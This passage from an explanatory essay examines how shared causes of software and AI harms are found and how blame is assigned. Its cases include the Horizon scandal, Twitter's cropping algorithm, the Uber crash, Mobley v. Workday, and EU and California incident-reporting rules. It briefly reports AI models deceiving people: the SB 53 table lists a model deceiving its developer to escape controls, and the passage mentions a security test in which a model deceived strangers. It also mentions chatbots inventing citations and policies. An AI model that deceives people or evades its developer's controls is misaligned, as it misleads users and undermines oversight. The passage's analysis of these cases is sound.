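Naming was easy, since a missing £2,000 is hard to overlook. The process failed at blaming, when Post Office staff told Hamilton and many others that they were the only ones having trouble with Horizon. A sub-postmaster who believed this would reasonably suspect their own arithmetic, or their assistant. They could not check whether it was true, because only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see other branches' accounts. In 2010 staff from both organisations met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. The risks listed in the meeting notes included branches losing confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and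 a possible effect on current court cases.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and a defendant who had only one branch's figures could rarely find any. Each conviction then looked like further evidence that sub-postmasters were stealing.

In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, helped found a campaign group. Eventually 555 people sued together. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. After a television drama about Bates aired in January 2024, about 50 more people contacted lawyers within days, much as the women in Chicago had telephoned the station.

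Horizon was conventional software, which made it easier to investigate than a trained model would be. Its faults were programming errors, and Fujitsu kept a log of the known ones, which the claimants' expert could search once the Post Office disclosed it. A model that gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000 may have no bug to log. Its developer could sincerely say that engineers had found no error, so the people the model harms would depend even more on comparing their cases.

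### The tests of Twitter's cropping algorithm

A sub-postmaster could not run another branch's transactions through Horizon, but Twitter's users could test its image software on pictures they chose, and they forced a change within months.

Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a large picture to show in a post. In September 2020 a user posted what he called "a horrible experiment", which Shaffer Shane (2023) examines in detail in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*. He made two very tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and reversed the order in the second. Twitter showed McConnell both times, so position could not explain the choice. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, the user swapped the ties and got the same result.

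Until then, anyone who noticed a bad crop had only a single example. Shaffer Shane argues that the user had discovered a format, a way of testing the algorithm that others could copy and adapt. People tried other pairs of faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Each of them was in effect rerunning the system with one factor changed, and newspaper readers could still understand the results from screenshots.

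The viral posts were a poor measure of how often the algorithm preferred white faces, because people share startling results and forget dull ones. Twitter's own audit, published in May 2021, found a difference of 4 per cent from parity in favour of white people over Black people, and of 8 per cent in favour of women over men. The posts had found a real bias but made it look much larger than it was. Shaffer Shane also observes that they located the racism in the algorithm itself rather than in the wider arrangement of people and technology around it, which helped the case for removing the algorithm. As Ananny notes, the algorithm had learned from data on where people look in pictures, so part of the cause predated the algorithm.

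Twitter dropped the algorithm and said it had been wrong to use any algorithm for cropping. This was easy to concede because users could choose their own crops. It was harder for the Post Office to admit fault, because convictions and years of accounts depended on Horizon being right. Job applicants are closer to the sub-postmasters than to Twitter's users, since they cannot easily test an employer's system with many versions of an application and seldom see a score.

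### Moral crumple zones

Until someone identifies a shared cause, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes the reverse: a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of a system the operator had little control over. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there believed a valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light went out when the plant sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had moved.

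The sub-postmasters fit the description, but they were worse off than Elish's operators because many of them had made no mistake.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed her as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

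Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. An ordinary driver in that seat might well have lost focus too, so it was reasonable to blame Vasquez, but not her alone.

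Elish's term applies only to people who had limited control, so it doesn't cover everyone whom a court punishes after an AI failure. The lawyers who filed invented citations, for example, had full control over whether to look them up.

### Mobley v. Workday

Some institutions can pool cases that would otherwise stay separate. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and has not got any of them. To any single employer, he was one unsuccessful applicant among thousands. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

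In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed some of the claims, including intentional discrimination. She allowed the claim of *disparate impact*, which means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Mobley then asked to bring the age claim as a *collective action*, which other people can choose to join.

American law allows this only for people who are "similarly situated". Lin explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that a similarity counts only if it helps decide the claims. At this early stage, Mobley had to make substantial allegations, with some support, that one policy had affected everybody. He pointed to Workday's AI recommendation system, and four other applicants over 40 declared that they had made hundreds of applications through Workday with almost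 no success. Their claims "rise and fall together" because the question of whether the system disadvantages older people has the same answer for all of them.

Workday objected that the applicants differed in their qualifications and in how often employers had rejected them. Lin replied that these differences did not matter yet, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen even to someone who is not the best candidate. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

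One limit in the order resembles the substitution test for deployers. The collective excludes applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose. Lin reasoned that in that situation Workday is no more responsible than a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by age.

The order also separates the common question from the personal ones. A court could first decide whether the system discriminates, and then consider each person's damages. At the first stage, nobody has to prove that Workday kept them from getting a particular job, which would be impossible for most applicants.

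The next problem was notifying applicants. An applicant may not know which company's software an employer uses, or whether AI scored the application. Workday did not want to disclose its customer list, so in August 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) tentatively ruled that applicants would have to type in the names of employers themselves, and that Workday should pay for the extra processing.

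By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists two important rulings from that summer. In June, Workday won the right to withhold its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege covers them. In July, Lin refused to let the company immediately appeal her decision that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law.

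On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company also opposed proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of people. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027 and will now examine the evidence more closely. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

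Workday mainly argues that no single policy exists. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

Workday also makes a comparison that looks like a substitution test. The applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the feature could sharply reduce applicants' chances and both sets of results would still look like near-total rejection. Suppose older applicants get a positive reply from 5 per cent of employers without the feature and 3 per cent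 of those with it. The feature would have cut their chances by two-fifths, but someone who applied to 20 employers of each kind would expect one positive reply from the first group and 0.6 from the second. People who join such a case are also likely to have failed almost everywhere. A useful comparison would include every applicant, successful or not, and use graduation years to estimate age, as the 2025 order suggested.

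A California court similarly brought together the suits against OpenAI over users' deaths because they raise common questions.

### Reporting serious incidents

Lawsuits depend on people who have already identified an injury and blamed somebody for it. Incident reports from companies could, in principle, reveal a pattern even when nobody has done so. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require companies to report incidents.

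| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with "systemic risk" | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | The provider, roughly the developer of the system; deployers must alert the provider | The developer of the model | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| **What** | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same kinds of incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or from loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises catastrophic risk |
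| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| **To whom** | The national authority where it happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Most of what the first column describes is not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which will apply to recruitment software from December 2027. The duty for the most capable general-purpose models already applies.

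California's law covers few of the harms in the earlier examples. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. That clearly excludes a rejected applicant's case, and probably that of a teenager who dies after months of conversations with a chatbot. The law probably doesn't cover the July 2026 security test either, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived strangers rather than its developer.

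The European definition is broader because it includes breaches of fundamental rights, which can cover discrimination by a hiring program. But a provider has to report only after establishing a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It would struggle to do so for a single rejection, because the discrimination is visible only when somebody compares many applicants. The duty therefore works best for harms that are obvious from a single case, such as a machine injuring its operator.

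Drug regulators set a lower threshold for reporting. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which followed the thalidomide disaster, asks doctors and patients to report a suspected side effect even if they are unsure the medicine caused it. The regulator then looks for patterns in the reports.

Authorities could link some reports. National authorities in the EU must report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can compare them across countries. Until a provider has told the authorities, the Act also forbids it to change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a rerun should still be possible. But if five companies build products on one model, authorities may receive five reports about five products, and someone has to ask which model each product uses before the link is visible. In California a single office receives all the reports, including those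 from the public, but the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, first due in 2027. Neither law requires anyone to tell an injured person that others have reported the same problem.

### Young's account of structural injustice

Finding a shared cause does not always identify a culprit. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used an invented example to discuss this problem in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011).

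Sandy is a single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She works in a shop in a suburban mall, a long bus ride away. She cannot find anything affordable near work, so she decides she needs a car, which leaves less for rent. She finds a small flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit and she has spent her savings on the car. She may soon be homeless, although her decisions were sensible, the landlords and agents she met obeyed the law, and most of them treated her decently.

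Young thinks that Sandy still suffers an injustice, because the housing market puts a large group of people in danger of losing their homes while it gives others more choice. She calls this *structural injustice*. Under the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, people are responsible only if their wrongful acts caused the harm, so nobody is responsible here. Under her alternative, the *social connection model*, everyone whose ordinary actions help keep the process going shares responsibility, including tenants and buyers. This responsibility means working with others to change the process in future, and doesn't imply guilt about the past.

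Young asks people to judge how much they should do by considering how much power they have over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together. By these criteria, a large employer has more responsibility than an applicant for how screening software treats people, though Young would not excuse the applicant entirely.

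Critics think this excuses the powerful. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who have a duty to change something and do nothing year after year must at some point be guilty of that. Otherwise, they can keep postponing the duty without consequence. The political theorist Maeve McKeown later proposed separating injustices that no one could prevent from two kinds for which powerful organisations can be blamed: those they could prevent but don't, and those they maintain on purpose because they profit.

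McKeown's division fits the AI cases better than Young's single category. The shortage of jobs for new analysts may be close to Sandy's situation, since no employer can end it alone. OpenAI, by contrast, chose how much users' thumbs-up ratings should count in training and could reverse that decision in a day. The Post Office kept prosecuting people after its staff had discussed the bugs. Young never meant her model to replace liability where somebody has done wrong, but a company could use her language of shared responsibility to play down its own liability.

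### Individual and system remedies

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein distinguish two kinds of policy in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). An i-frame policy tries to change what individuals do within a system, as a calorie label does. An s-frame policy changes the system, as a tax or a ban does. Both men had spent years working on i-frame policies and concluded that such policies usually had small effects. They also argue that companies promote i-frame policies to avoid regulation. For example, the oil company BP popularised the personal carbon footprint.

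They worry that weak remedies displace strong ones. In experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a nudge towards green electricity. The fall disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Critics reply that the two kinds of policy often go together, and a few experiments are weak evidence about how governments behave.

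Telling students to light their own faces for an exam camera is an i-frame remedy. Most AI harms offer at least four places to act, and the example of invented citations shows how much the results can differ between them. Suppose again that lawyers draft 100,000 filings with AI, the model invents an authority in 5 per cent of them, and lawyers miss 2 per cent of the inventions. The effects below are assumptions.

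| Change | Who makes it | Bad filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 |
| Warnings cut the share that lawyers miss to 1.8% | Each lawyer | 90 |
| The model invents authorities half as often | Developer | 50 |
| Software checks every citation and stops 90% of the bad filings | Law firm or court | 10 |
| All three | | 4 or 5 |

The order of the rows could change with other figures, and people respond to the changes the rows describe. If the better model made lawyers trust it more, so that they missed 5 per cent of its inventions, there would be 125 bad filings, more than at the start. A check that does not depend on anyone's attention avoids that problem.

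Law works by making somebody carry out one of the actions in the other rows, so it does not need a row of its own. It is slow and can lock in a poor solution. But it reaches firms that would buy the checking software only if they had to, and it can stop a careful firm from losing business to a careless one.

Advice is still useful to people who cannot wait for the cause to be fixed. A lawyer with a filing due tonight can look up the cases, but a better model next year will come too late to help. Advice becomes objectionable when an organisation offers it instead of fixing a cause that it could fix.

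### When "structural" becomes an excuse

A deployer can make the opposite mistake by describing a failure as a property of AI in general, and so avoid asking whether it tested the product. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he asked for the money, the airline argued, in the words of the tribunal that heard the case, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made Air Canada pay. Chatbots' tendency to invent policies is a shared cause, but it is also the reason a deployer should check what its own chatbot tells customers about refunds.

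When several organisations are involved, each can blame another. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday told the court it only supplies software and did not itself reject anybody. An employer could answer that it only followed the software's ranking. Some legislatures have begun to rule out the employer's excuse. The journalist Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

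Users can also blame a shared cause to avoid responsibility for their own choices. The lawyer who deleted only the quotation marks around invented quotations already knew that the tool had failed him. If courts treated every such filing as the model's fault, lawyers would have less reason to check, and by the arithmetic above, the number of bad filings would probably rise.

When a bad legal filing happens only because a model made something up and a lawyer was careless, the developer and the lawyer can each be fully responsible for their own part. Much of the confusion comes from assuming that holding the developer responsible makes the user less responsible. Blame should depend on what someone knew and could reasonably have done, but the remedy should be whichever change would prevent the most harm, even if the best person to make it did nothing wrong.

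The end of the Horizon affair shows how hard it is to be fair to individuals once a shared cause has come to light. The harm came from people's decisions about what to disclose as well as from the software. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified on its behalf had known about bugs and not mentioned them. Convicted sub-postmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

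In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions one by one. It quashed 39, including Jo Hamilton's, and upheld three because it found that they had not depended on Horizon's figures. Reviewing each case was careful but far too slow for hundreds of people, some of whom were dying. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. Ministers accepted that this would clear some people who had stolen, and they required anyone seeking compensation to sign a statement that they had not stolen.
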